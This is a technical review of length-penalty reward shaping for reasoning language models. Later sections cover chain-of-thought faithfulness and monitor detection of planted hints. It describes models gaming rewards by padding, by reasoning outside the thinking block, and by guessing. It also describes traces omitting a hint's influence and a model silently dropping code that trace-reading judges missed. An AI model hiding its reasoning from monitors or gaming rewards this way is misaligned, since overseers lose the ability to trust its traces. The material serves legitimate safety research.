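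Yeo and colleagues wanted correct answers to be short but wrong ones to be long, on the reasoning that a model that is unlikely to be right should keep thinking. They used a cosine curve to move smoothly between a reward at zero length (r₀) and a reward at the maximum length (r₁):

reward = r₁ + ½ × (r₀ − r₁) × (1 + cos(π × length ÷ maximum length))

Correct and wrong answers have separate values of r₀ and r₁, and a response that reaches the length limit gets a fixed penalty. Suppose the reward for a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.5 as length increases to the limit, while the reward for a wrong one rises from −1 to −0.5. Halfway to the limit, a correct answer gets 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.75.

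Yeo and colleagues found that lowering the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones made the traces longer. They call this "trained risk aversion", because the model has to be more confident before answering is worthwhile. But a reward that favours long wrong answers also favours padding, and with enough training the model began to repeat itself on hard problems. Yeo and colleagues therefore added a penalty for repeated phrases.

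### Budgets that follow difficulty

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* proposes a method called LASER, which gives a correct answer a bonus of 0.5 if it stays within a target length. A longer correct answer loses only the bonus. With a single target, though, hard problems get no more room than easy ones. An extended version, LASER-D, sorts problems into easy, medium and hard according to the share of correct rollouts and gives each class its own target. Every 20 steps or so, the software revises the targets using a sample of about 500 problems. It estimates how many correct answers would fit within a given limit:

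expected correct answers = share of responses that fit × minimum number correct in the class

With eight rollouts, the minimum number of correct answers is six for an easy problem, three for a medium one and one for a hard one. At these minimums, a length limit that fits half of the responses would leave three expected correct answers on an easy problem but only 0.5 on a hard one, so the hard problem needs a longer limit.

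*DAST* (2025) sets a budget for each problem from a set of sampled answers. *Incentivizing Dual Process Thinking for Efficient Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives the formula as:

budget = p × average length of correct answers + (1 − p) × longest length

Here p is the share of answers that are correct. If the correct answers average 2,000 tokens and the longest answer has 8,000, the budget is 3,500 tokens when p is 75% and 6,500 when it is 25%. DAST uses the budget to rank the sampled answers, then trains the model on pairs of better and worse ones instead of using reinforcement learning.

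A developer can also vary the length penalty according to how often the model answers correctly. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) describes an adaptive length penalty that is larger per token on problems the model usually solves. GRPO-λ applies a length penalty only to the groups with the highest shares of correct answers, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

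### When guessing pays

A price on tokens can make a careless answer more profitable than a careful one. Suppose a quick guess uses 500 tokens and is right 30% of the time, while long reasoning uses 10,000 tokens and is right 70% of the time. A correct answer earns 1, and every 1,000 tokens cost c. If the developer charges every answer, the average rewards are:

guessing = 0.3 − 0.5c

reasoning = 0.7 − 10c

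If the developer charges only correct answers, they are:

guessing = 0.3 × (1 − 0.5c)

reasoning = 0.7 × (1 − 10c)

| Price per 1,000 tokens | Answers charged | Guessing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | All | 0.275 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | Correct only | 0.2925 | 0.35 |
| 0.07 | Correct only | 0.2895 | 0.21 |

Charging only correct answers makes reasoning the better choice at a price of 0.05, but guessing wins again at 0.07. The gate moves the threshold without removing it. With lengths in thousands of tokens, the highest price at which reasoning still pays is:

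all answers charged: difference in accuracy ÷ difference in length

correct answers charged: difference in accuracy ÷ difference in (accuracy × length)

The next table applies these formulas to three problems, with the same two lengths.

| Guess is right | Reasoning is right | Threshold, all charged | Threshold, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.016 | 0.076 |
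| 30% | 100% | 0.074 | 0.071 |

The gate helps most on the hard problem in the second row, because most long attempts there fail and no longer incur a length penalty. In the third row, reasoning never fails, so the gate removes the penalty only from failed guesses. This makes guessing slightly more attractive.

Capping the total penalty gives firmer protection against rewarding guessing over reasoning. Under Arora and Zanette's formula, long reasoning in the main example earns at least 0.7 × (1 − α) on average, and guessing earns at most 0.3. Reasoning therefore earns more on average whenever α is below 0.57, regardless of the lengths. If reasoning were right only 40% of the time, α would have to be below 0.25 to guarantee this.

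Arora and Zanette also prove that their reward preserves accuracy, but the proof assumes a model that can learn to solve every training problem with certainty. It therefore doesn't cover the trade-off between a short guess and a longer, more reliable attempt.

Developers can also remove problems that are easy to guess. For Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI had a model guess each answer eight times without reasoning and dropped the problem if any guess was right. This test would remove 94% of problems that the model guesses correctly 30% of the time, but only about a third of those it guesses correctly 5% of the time. The company wanted to stop faulty reasoning from earning a reward, but the filter also makes guessing less rewarding under a length penalty.

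### Two faults in the usual formula

A common reward gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer 1 − γ × length, where γ is the penalty per token. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) identify two faults in this reward.

They call one of them dilution of the length baseline. Wrong answers have no length term, but they still count towards the group's mean reward. Subtracting that mean from a correct answer's reward gives:

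advantage before division = (1 − p) − γ × (length − p × average correct length)

Here p is the share of correct answers in the group. The formula compares an answer's length with p times the average length of correct answers, when it should use the full average. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. The average is 5,000 tokens, but the formula's baseline is 1,250, so even the shorter answer counts as 2,750 tokens too long. The two advantages are 0.61 and 0.51. With the full average as the baseline, they would be 0.80 and 0.70.

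Dilution reduces the advantage of being correct, but the gap between the two answers stays at 0.10, so the reward favours the shorter one just as strongly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely reverses the reduction, giving the two answers advantages of 1.88 and 1.57, compared with 1.73 for both without a length penalty. Dilution is therefore mainly a problem for methods that skip the division, including Arora and Zanette's.

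The other fault is that the penalty isn't adjusted for the difficulty of the problem. At the same rate, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens loses 0.60 even if the problem needed that much reasoning, while one of 1,000 tokens loses only 0.05 even if most of it was padding. Above 20,000 tokens, a correct answer scores less than a wrong one.

Peng and colleagues address both faults by calculating separate advantages for correctness and length:

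advantage = correctness advantage − β × p × (length score − average length score of the other correct answers)

The length score is the same sigmoid that Arora and Zanette use, β is a weight, and wrong answers have no length term. Comparing correct answers only with one another removes the dilution, and multiplying by p weakens the penalty on hard problems. With β at 0.2, length changes the advantages of the two correct answers in the example by 0.02, while correctness contributes 0.86. The advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, so the length term stays below 0.2 even when all eight answers are correct.

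Their tests support the correction for difficulty more strongly than the correction for dilution, which compares lengths separately. On AIME 2025, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 26.5% with both corrections, 21.9% without the one for difficulty and 25.4% without the one for dilution. The latter difference, 1.1 points, is weak evidence on a 30-problem test. On MATH500, the correction for dilution reduced the average response from 3,973 tokens to 3,248, with almost the same accuracy.

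*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) corrects advantages after calculating them, because a length penalty can give a long correct answer a negative advantage. Wrong answers can also get a positive one. The reward is −1 for responses that exceed the token limit and 0 for other wrong answers, so a wrong answer within the limit would get an advantage of +2.65 if the other seven responses in its group were too long. The method caps the advantage of every wrong answer at 0 and raises any negative advantage of a correct answer to the smallest positive one in the group. This protects long correct answers, but it can also cancel the length penalty. If all eight answers in a group are correct, with advantages of +1 for the four short ones and −1 for the four long ones, the correction gives all eight +1.

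## Do length penalties cut waste or cut reasoning?

A length penalty applies equally to the tenth repetition of a check and to the step that solves the problem. A model that writes less may therefore have dropped padding, useful reasoning or both. Its accuracy helps show which, but mainly on problems hard enough for the reasoning to matter.

### Long answers and wrong answers

Wrong answers tend to be much longer than right ones. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, averaged 3,518 tokens for right answers on MATH500 and 11,519 for wrong ones. The gap was smaller for Phi-4, which averaged 529 tokens for right answers and 1,107 for wrong ones.

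These averages combine answers to different problems, and hard problems lead to both longer attempts and more mistakes. Suppose a model always writes 2,000 tokens on an easy problem, which it gets right 90% of the time, and 10,000 tokens on a hard one, which it gets right 10% of the time. With equally many attempts at each, its right answers average 2,800 tokens and its wrong ones 9,200, although length had no effect on accuracy in either problem.

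Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Re²* by comparing 128 answers to the same question. Accuracy still fell as length rose. They attribute this to early mistakes, such as choosing the wrong method, from which the model rarely recovers however much more it writes. To test this, they cut wrong answers off at different points and had the model continue from there. For most of these answers, continuing from just the first 20% of the text gave the model a much lower chance of success than starting afresh.

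Long responses may therefore result from a mistake, and penalising length would not prevent the mistake. Wang and colleagues instead trained models to abandon a failing attempt and start again. The reward for a restart equalled the model's estimated chance of solving the problem from scratch. Restarts rose from 0.5% of responses to over 30%, and accuracy was higher than with DAPO for the same number of tokens generated in training.

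The effect of length also seems to depend on how hard the problem is for the model. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models and compared each answer's length with the average length of the right answers to the same question. Length affected accuracy mainly on questions that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest for answers at or slightly below that average, and lower for answers shorter or longer than that.

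The method partly produces this pattern, since accuracy can't vary much on questions that a model almost always or almost never solves. The middle group was also small, with only 36 of the 500 MATH500 questions for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 20 for the 4-billion one and 23 for the 8-billion one. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that harder problems should always get a larger token budget, because extra tokens may add little when a model has almost no chance of solving a problem.

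### Shorter answers without a length penalty

Answers often get shorter even when the reward has no length term. When He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on correctness alone, its average response on four benchmarks fell from 11,078 tokens to 7,767, while accuracy rose from 52.7% to 54.8%. The 6,144-token training limit probably contributed, because an unfinished answer scores 0.

The paper's own method, CARE, reduced the average to 6,907 tokens, 38% below the untrained model. Training on correctness alone cut length by 30%, so comparing CARE with the untrained model overstates the savings from the length term.

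CARE sorts the 16 rollouts for a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. The reward falls with length if the shorter half is more accurate and rises with length if the longer half is. If the halves are equally accurate, as they always are when all the rollouts are correct or all are wrong, the reward has no length term.

The 4-billion-parameter model was 2.6 percentage points more accurate when trained with CARE than when trained on correctness alone. That lead averaged only 0.7 points over three repeated evaluations, so it is less certain than the saving in tokens.

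### Large savings on easy problems, losses on harder ones

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, designed a length term that weakens as answers get longer. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right one earns:

reward = 1 + α ÷ √length

With α = 4, shortening a correct answer from 600 tokens to 300 adds 0.068 to the reward, but going from 10,000 to 7,000 adds only 0.008. The idea is that long answers usually belong to hard problems, where correctness should take priority over brevity.

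They trained only on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems and averaged three training runs for each value of α. The table gives accuracy and average token count for a seven-billion-parameter model.

| α | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6% / 1,629 | 92.4% / 4,141 | 54.7% / 12,816 |
| 4 | 90.1% / 218 | 91.3% / 1,906 | 55.7% / 9,058 |
| 8 | 91.9% / 139 | 88.5% / 1,362 | 50.7% / 9,618 |
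| 10 | 87.6% / 133 | 78.9% / 816 | 42.3% / 7,242 |

At α = 8, the model used 91% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost less than a point of accuracy, so nearly all the text it cut there was waste. The same model lost 3.9 points on MATH500, which a developer who tested it only on GSM8K would have missed. Raising α from 8 to 10 lowered MATH500 accuracy by another 9.6 points.

Ling and colleagues saw a similarly sharp drop with Arora and Zanette's reward at its highest setting, where a right answer can lose up to 0.4. They suggest that a strong penalty can push the reward for a long right answer towards zero, and that accuracy collapses once answers become too short for the model's ability. The first explanation doesn't fit well, since a right answer still earned at least 0.6 in that comparison. In their own method, a right answer always earns more than 1, and accuracy still fell sharply at α = 10.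 At that setting, a right answer of 100 tokens earns 2 and one of 1,600 tokens earns 1.25, so short answers can earn more reward on average even if they are right only two-thirds as often.

They first tried GRPO, but answers shortened very rapidly and the model optimized for length at the expense of accuracy. They attribute this to how GRPO's division by the standard deviation affects groups in which every answer is right. They then used an algorithm that leaves out that division.

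### Five runs that differed in reward and seed

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 reward configurations under otherwise identical conditions. The study trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps on about 15,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per group and a limit of 8,192 tokens for reasoning. All 11 configurations included a format reward.

In the main series, a right answer earned 1 plus a bonus for brevity:

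reward for a right answer = 1 + 0.3 × (1 − length ÷ 8,192)

Two runs had no length term for wrong answers and differed only in their random seed. The other three added one with weight β:

reward for a wrong answer = −β × (1 − length ÷ 8,192)

The table shows accuracy and average tokens on MATH500.

| Step | Right answers only, run 1 | Right answers only, run 2 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
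| Start | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

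All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even at β = 0.01. One of the two runs without that term also collapsed.

By step 400, the second run had halved the length of its responses and lost only one point of accuracy. The reward kept favouring shorter answers, and accuracy fell 20 points over the next 400 steps. The same penalty thus removed waste first and reasoning later, because the reward set no limit on shortening.

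Even the surviving run did worse than its MATH500 score suggests. It scored 33.2% on OlympiadBench, compared with 55.3% for the original model. On AIME 2025, it solved three of the 30 problems, while the original model solved nine.

### Did penalties on wrong answers cause the collapse?

Lee and colleagues attribute training collapse to penalising wrong answers for length. They report that all eight runs they classify as doing this collapsed, compared with one of the other six. They argue that the penalty steadily pushes the model towards shorter reasoning, and that when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's normalisation turns tiny differences in length into very large updates.

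The printed formula doesn't match this account. With β at 0.10, a wrong answer of 819 tokens loses 0.09, while one of 7,373 tokens loses 0.01. The term therefore favours long wrong answers, whereas the analysis assumes a penalty of β × length, which favours short ones. If the software followed the printed formula, these three runs didn't test the explanation. The run with the largest β had the longest responses of the three at every checkpoint, which hints that the software did follow it.

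The same question applies to three other configurations that collapsed. One, ReCut, also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. Another adapts a reward from *GRPO-LEAD* (Zhang and Zuo, 2025) and gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. It ended at 55.8% on MATH500, and a length term on wrong answers can't have caused that collapse because it had none. Only the third, GRPO+LP, clearly penalizes long wrong answers more than short ones. It subtracts 0.3 × length ÷ 8,192 from the reward for every answer, and it finished at 68.0% with 561 tokens.

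The claim about explosive updates contains a mathematical error. The proof correctly gives advantages of +1 and −1 for a group of two wrong answers, but then includes the incorrect step that these diverge to infinity as the two lengths converge. This is impossible because GRPO's advantages have a ceiling, which is 3.87 for a group of 16.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the weight β cancels, so even a small β has its full effect. Such groups are rare. Even if the model solves a problem only 20% of the time, just 2.8% of groups of 16 contain no right answer. In a typical mixed group, a β of 0.01 can change an advantage by only about 0.02 over the full range of lengths, compared with about 0.6 for the brevity bonus on right answers.

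There were also too few runs to show that β made a difference. If half of all runs without the term collapse, as one of the two did, three more runs would all collapse by chance one time in eight. The run that collapsed without the term also closely followed the one with β = 0.01.

The bonus for short right answers, which all five runs had, is another possible cause. It has its full effect in groups where every answer is right, which make up 44% of groups of 16 on problems that a model solves 95% of the time. This explanation would fit what Ling and colleagues saw when they tried GRPO. It doesn't explain why one run survived, but answers may have shortened at different speeds with the two seeds. The surviving run's answers were still getting shorter at step 1,200, and its accuracy had fallen 3.4 points in the last 200 steps.

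The simplest reward that He and colleagues tested subtracted length ÷ 6,144 from the correctness score of every response, so it penalized long wrong answers too. The 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed after about 35 steps, but the 8-billion one stayed fairly stable. In the 4-billion one, length fell and then rose again as wrong answers grew longer and fewer responses reached an answer. Penalizing wrong answers for length is therefore risky, but it doesn't always make a model's reasoning ever shorter.

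Lee and colleagues also found that rewards with a fixed length threshold stayed stable. They attribute this to the rewards having no gradient with respect to length, but GRPO never uses the gradient of the reward function. A more likely reason is that once every answer is under the threshold, shortening it further doesn't increase the reward.

### A penalty that adjusts during training

Lee and colleagues propose a reward called ACOER, which gives wrong answers no length term and adjusts the bonus for right ones:

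reward for a right answer = 1 + α × log(1 + 5 × (1 − length ÷ B)) ÷ log 6

The budget B is 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight α starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time. If accuracy has dropped by two points or more, α shrinks by 5% instead. The logarithm is undefined for answers longer than 1.2 × B, which is only 2% above the average, so the software must handle those answers another way.

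| Training | MATH500 | MATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% / 5,553 | 76.4% / 7,958 | 30.0% / 13,298 | 55.3% / 9,579 |
| Correctness only | 88.8% / 4,091 | 77.6% / 6,277 | 33.3% / 11,836 | 56.2% / 7,982 |
| Fixed bonus, surviving run | 84.4% / 2,255 | 70.9% / 4,149 | 10.0% / 8,191 | 33.2% / 4,767 |
| ACOER | 88.4% / 2,134 | 78.1% / 3,509 | 36.7% / 8,922 | 55.3% / 5,177 |

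ACOER's result is the best evidence here that a length term can remove mostly waste. Compared with training on correctness alone, ACOER nearly halved the tokens used on MATH500 and kept accuracy almost the same on all four tests. The model trained with the fixed bonus wrote answers of similar length but scored 22 points lower on OlympiadBench, so average length doesn't determine how much ability a model loses.

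Accuracy on the hardest MATH500 problems still fell slightly, from 78.4% to 74.6%, as the average response fell from 8,404 tokens to 3,986. Lee and colleagues say that differences of one or two points between the stable methods aren't statistically significant.

ACOER's stability is less certain than its scores, because the result comes from a single training run and a change of seed was enough to make the fixed bonus collapse. Lowering α also doesn't weaken the pressure for brevity in groups where every answer is right, because α cancels there. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the moving budget may increase that pressure, since dividing the length by a smaller budget raises the reward for each token saved.

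### Guessing before the tokens run out

A model can also save tokens by answering before it has finished working through the problem. Zhang and Zuo saw this when they trained models under a token limit. Single-answer accuracy improved, but the share of questions that the model got right in every sample tended to fall. This happened even without a length reward, and adding one sped it up. They attribute it to the 1-or-0 reward, since an unfinished answer scores 0 and a guess might score 1.

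Their length reward compares each right answer with the other right answers to the same question. An answer one standard deviation longer than average earns 0.95, and one a standard deviation shorter earns 1.05. To discourage guessing, they lowered the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −1. If a right answer earns about 1, a model with a chance p of being right earns about 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when p is above one-half.

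This argument would work if the model could earn 0 by declining to answer, but under their rule any response without the right answer gets −1, including one that runs out of tokens. A guess is therefore still better than no answer. When the reward depends only on correctness, the change makes no difference under GRPO, since rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as 1 and 0.

Zhang and Zuo nevertheless report that the change improved both single-answer accuracy and consistency. It may have helped by weakening the length reward, since it doubles the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which roughly halves the influence of length in groups that contain both.

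Another part of their method may work against careful reasoning on easy problems. They multiply each advantage by a weight based on the share of correct answers, to reward rare successes and punish mistakes on easy questions. When every answer in a group is correct, the weight is 0.48 for positive advantages and 1.50 for negative ones. The longer answers in such a group have negative advantages even though they are correct, so they get the 1.50 weight meant for mistakes.

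### Padding and hidden reasoning

Rewarding longer responses can lead to repetition, as Yeo and colleagues found. Something similar happened when He and colleagues added length ÷ 6,144 to the reward of every response. Responses quickly grew towards the token limit, and in the smallest and largest models the share that contained a final answer fell to about 35% or 40%. Accuracy among the finished responses hardly changed. In one response, the model calculated the perimeter of a room, wrote "Wait", and did the same calculation again.

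A model can also keep reasoning outside the thinking block, where the reward doesn't count it. Some developers train models to choose between thinking first and answering directly, and give a higher reward for a correct answer without thinking. They classify a response as direct if its thinking block is empty. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models exploit this by closing the block immediately and then reasoning at length in the answer. In an early version of one such model, AutoThink, the supposedly direct answers to AIME 2024 problems averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for responses with thinking.

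Setting one token limit for all direct answers doesn't work well, because a direct answer to a hard problem can be longer than a full trace for an easy one. Gan and colleagues set a separate limit for each question, equal to twice the average length of the final written solutions in responses with thinking. Within the limit, a correct direct answer earns 2 and a wrong one −1. A direct answer over the limit gets −2 even if it is correct.

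With this rule, direct answers to AIME 2024 problems averaged 995 tokens, and fewer than 10% of direct answers on any benchmark contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". The rewards can still favor direct answers that are less accurate. A model that is right 70% of the time when it thinks gets more reward by answering directly once its direct answers are right 57% of the time.

Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 37.0% to 41.0%, while tokens fell by 54%. Most of the reduction came from the responses with thinking, which averaged 6,736 tokens compared with 12,736 for the original model. Those responses had no length penalty apart from the training limit of 16,000 tokens. Hidden reasoning and direct answering explain less of the savings, and the model answered directly in fewer than 30% of responses on every benchmark.

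### Experiments that could settle the question

To find out why models collapse, a developer could compare four rewards: correctness only, a bonus for short correct answers, that bonus plus a penalty for long wrong answers, and that bonus plus a penalty for short wrong answers. Testing each with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, with five seeds per version, would take 40 runs. Lee and colleagues report 48 GPU-hours for a run of 1,200 steps, so the total would be 1,920 GPU-hours, a little under four times what their 11 configurations used.

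The runs should continue until answers stop getting shorter, since at step 400 none of the five runs in the main series had yet lost more than two points. The tests should include many problems that the original model solves only some of the time. AIME 2025 is too small, because one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. Lee and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of one or two points would take about 2,000 problems.

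A more direct test would be to take traces from the original model, delete the kinds of passage that the model trained with the length penalty no longer writes, and have the original model finish from the shortened versions. If its accuracy held up on hard problems, the deleted passages were mostly waste. If its accuracy fell more than it did when the same amount of text was deleted at random, the penalty had removed reasoning that the model needed.

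## Does training for brevity change what the written reasoning reveals?

Training a model to write less may remove parts of its reasoning that developers need to see, even if those parts don't help solve the problem. Suppose a model picks a diagnosis because the user mentioned that a colleague favoured it. Saying so doesn't make the answer more accurate, so a length penalty rewards leaving it out. Developers read reasoning traces, or have another model read them, partly to catch this kind of influence.

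The direct incentive to drop one sentence is small while traces are long, but it grows as training removes the rest of the text. Under Arora and Zanette's penalty with α at 0.4, a 20-token admission in a correct answer of about average length lowers the reward by about 0.002 if the lengths of correct answers to that problem have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens. If the standard deviation is only 50 tokens, the same admission lowers the reward by about 0.04.

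### Faithfulness, monitorability and planted hints

A trace is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so they infer it from the model's behaviour. Monitorability is narrower. It means that a monitor (a person or another model) can detect something specific from the trace, such as whether a user's opinion changed the answer.

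The AI company Anthropic tested this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint pointing to one option, such as a note that "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]". If the model switches to A when the note is there, the note probably influenced it, and the trace should mention that. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both mentioned hints less often on the difficult questions of GPQA than on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with a relative drop of 44% for Claude and 32% for DeepSeek-R1.

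### Shorter traces that admitted more

In a two-week project in early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on 2,400 mathematics problems using Arora and Zanette's length penalty, which applies only to correct answers. They then added hints to 5,000 MMLU questions. Whenever a model switched to the hinted option, they used a language model to judge whether the hint appeared in the trace as a reason.

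The share of switched answers with an honest trace rose, whereas it would have fallen if the penalty had hidden the hint's influence. The rise was larger with a stronger penalty and more training steps, and was roughly proportional to how much the model's traces on MATH500 had shortened.

Short traces might have been more faithful from the start, in which case training only made them more common. To test this, the researchers took the original Qwen3-4B's faithfulness rate at each trace length and calculated the overall rate those would give if its traces were as short as the trained model's. As an invented example, suppose the original model is faithful in 60% of short traces and 30% of long ones, and writes equally many of each, for an overall rate of 45%. If training makes 90% of the traces short, the expected rate is 57%. If the actual rate is 74%, the change in length accounts for 12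 points of the 29-point increase, and the other 17 points, or 59% of the increase, remain unexplained.

That is also the share they could not explain under the strongest penalty. They looked for a cause in how often the model backtracked and in its internal activations, but found none. Length could explain the other 41%, but they didn't show that it was the cause.

The faithfulness rate is also hard to compare before and after training, because it covers only answers that switched, and training can change which answers those are. Suppose a model switches its answer on 100 of 1,000 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint's influence on 30 of them. After training, it switches on 150 and mentions the influence on 80. The rate has risen from 30% to 53%, but the reasoning still omits the hint's influence on 70 questions.

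The researchers also asked the models whether the hint had been a significant factor. When the trace mentioned the hint, the model trained with the penalty was more likely to report using it. This difference remained when that model read the original model's traces, so its own clearer traces were not the only cause.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The two researchers on the later project say that Arora and Zanette had reached the opposite conclusion about their own models, and they attribute the disagreement mainly to how each team counted. Arora and Zanette searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The later project's judge looked for a statement in the trace that the answer depended on the hint. If a model mentions the professor's opinion, writes that it will reason independently and then adopts that opinion, its trace passes the keyword search but fails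 the judge's test.

The two researchers applied both measures to Arora and Zanette's published models. Faithfulness, as scored by the judge, increased with the length penalty. Their counts of mentions matched the original results within the margin of error for all but one model, but only after they tried putting the hint in different parts of the prompt. The hint's position alone changed the rates considerably.

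Both trends can occur in the same model, as in this invented example of 100 switched answers before and after training:

| What the trace does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the hint as a reason | 20 | 35 |
| Mentions the hint but claims to reason independently | 50 | 15 |
| Never mentions the hint | 30 | 50 |

Measured faithfulness would fall from 70% to 50% with a keyword search but rise from 20% to 35% with the judge. The judge's measure is closer to the definition of faithfulness, because a trace that denies a real influence is misleading. But any mention of the hint can still alert a reader to it, and in this example more traces don't mention it.

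### Shortcuts missing from the trace

The same project found that the model worked differently after training. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a 2,500-token text with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α at 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong answers, the model had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors.

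With 100 attempts per model, a gap of 10 points is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The comparison was with the untrained model, so the mathematics training itself may also have contributed to the drop. Still, the model had learned a strategy that a prompt could override, since telling it to work step by step restored the word-by-word check.

That shortcut was visible in the trace, but one in a programming task wasn't. The researchers asked models to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. The most compressed model often stopped copying just before the function's original position and left out everything after it. A judge reading the traces couldn't tell that it would do this. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, the model's performance recovered fully. It had been skipping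 text that needed only copying, but a user would still have received incomplete code.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* that shortening traces also frequently made models less safe, more prone to hallucination or less reliable across languages, and that the kind of damage varied by method. One variant they designed to limit these losses still cut length by 19.3%.

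### Three methods on three models

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of length pressure on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, using about 2,200 competition problems for training. ThinkPrune cuts every rollout off at 3,000 or 4,000 tokens and rewards only correctness. The Kimi k1.5 penalty depends on how a rollout's length compares with others in its group. The third method is Aggarwal and Welleck's exact budget, tested at 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

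They measured faithfulness by whether a trace helps an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases. Other language models saw one of its decisions, for example whether a patient has diabetes, and predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the trace. The score is:

faithfulness = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) ÷ (1 − accuracy without trace)

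For the original Qwen3-4B, the trace raised the observers' accuracy from 66.6% to 77.5%, a gain of 10.9 out of a possible 33.4 points, which gives a score of 32.7%. The table lists this score, followed by the model's consistency, which is how often it gives its most common answer when asked the same question ten times.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% / 90.9% | 32.7% / 89.1% | 38.4% / 91.9% |
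| ThinkPrune | 29.6% / 91.3% | 29.0% / 87.9% | 38.5% / 91.5% |
| Group penalty | 33.1% / 90.9% | 23.0% / 84.9% | 29.7% / 88.8% |
| Budget of 512 | 30.6% / 89.4% | 24.6% / 88.0% | 21.5% / 84.7% |
| Budget of 1,000 | 26.4% / 89.3% | 24.3% / 87.1% | 21.3% / 84.4% |
| Budget of 3,000 | 25.3% / 87.8% | 26.4% / 86.2% | 20.3% / 83.2% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases, but shortening alone doesn't explain this. The group penalty cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, yet its faithfulness score rose. Across all 15, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

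A model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict, even if its trace accurately describes its reasoning. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal levels. Its traces still named glucose as the main factor, but its faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

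Inconsistency accounts for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 cases. For Qwen3-4B with budgets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, it accounts for only about a quarter, so the traces themselves probably became less informative.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each trained model with its original and didn't train any model on correctness alone, so they can't separate the effect of length pressure from that of further training. The exact budget also reduced Olmo3-7B's general ability, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 92% to about 70% at all three budgets. But lost ability can't fully explain the drop in faithfulness, because Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy under the group penalty and still became much less faithful.

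### When a monitor loses the cue

To measure monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted two kinds of cue. One was the user's views, revealed in a request for help with a decision. The other was a sentence added to a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Another model read only the trace and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer.

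Their score first corrects for cued answers that the model would have given anyway. If a cue raises the share of an answer from 20% to 50%, at least 60% of the cued answers are due to the cue. A monitor that flags 45% of the cued answers therefore gets 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. False alarms then lower the score. If the monitor clears 95% of traces without the cue, and 90% of those where the model saw the cue but gave another answer, the final score is 0.75 × √(0.95 × 0.90) = 0.69.

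No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version on users' views, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began by summarising the user's profile and linking it to the answer.

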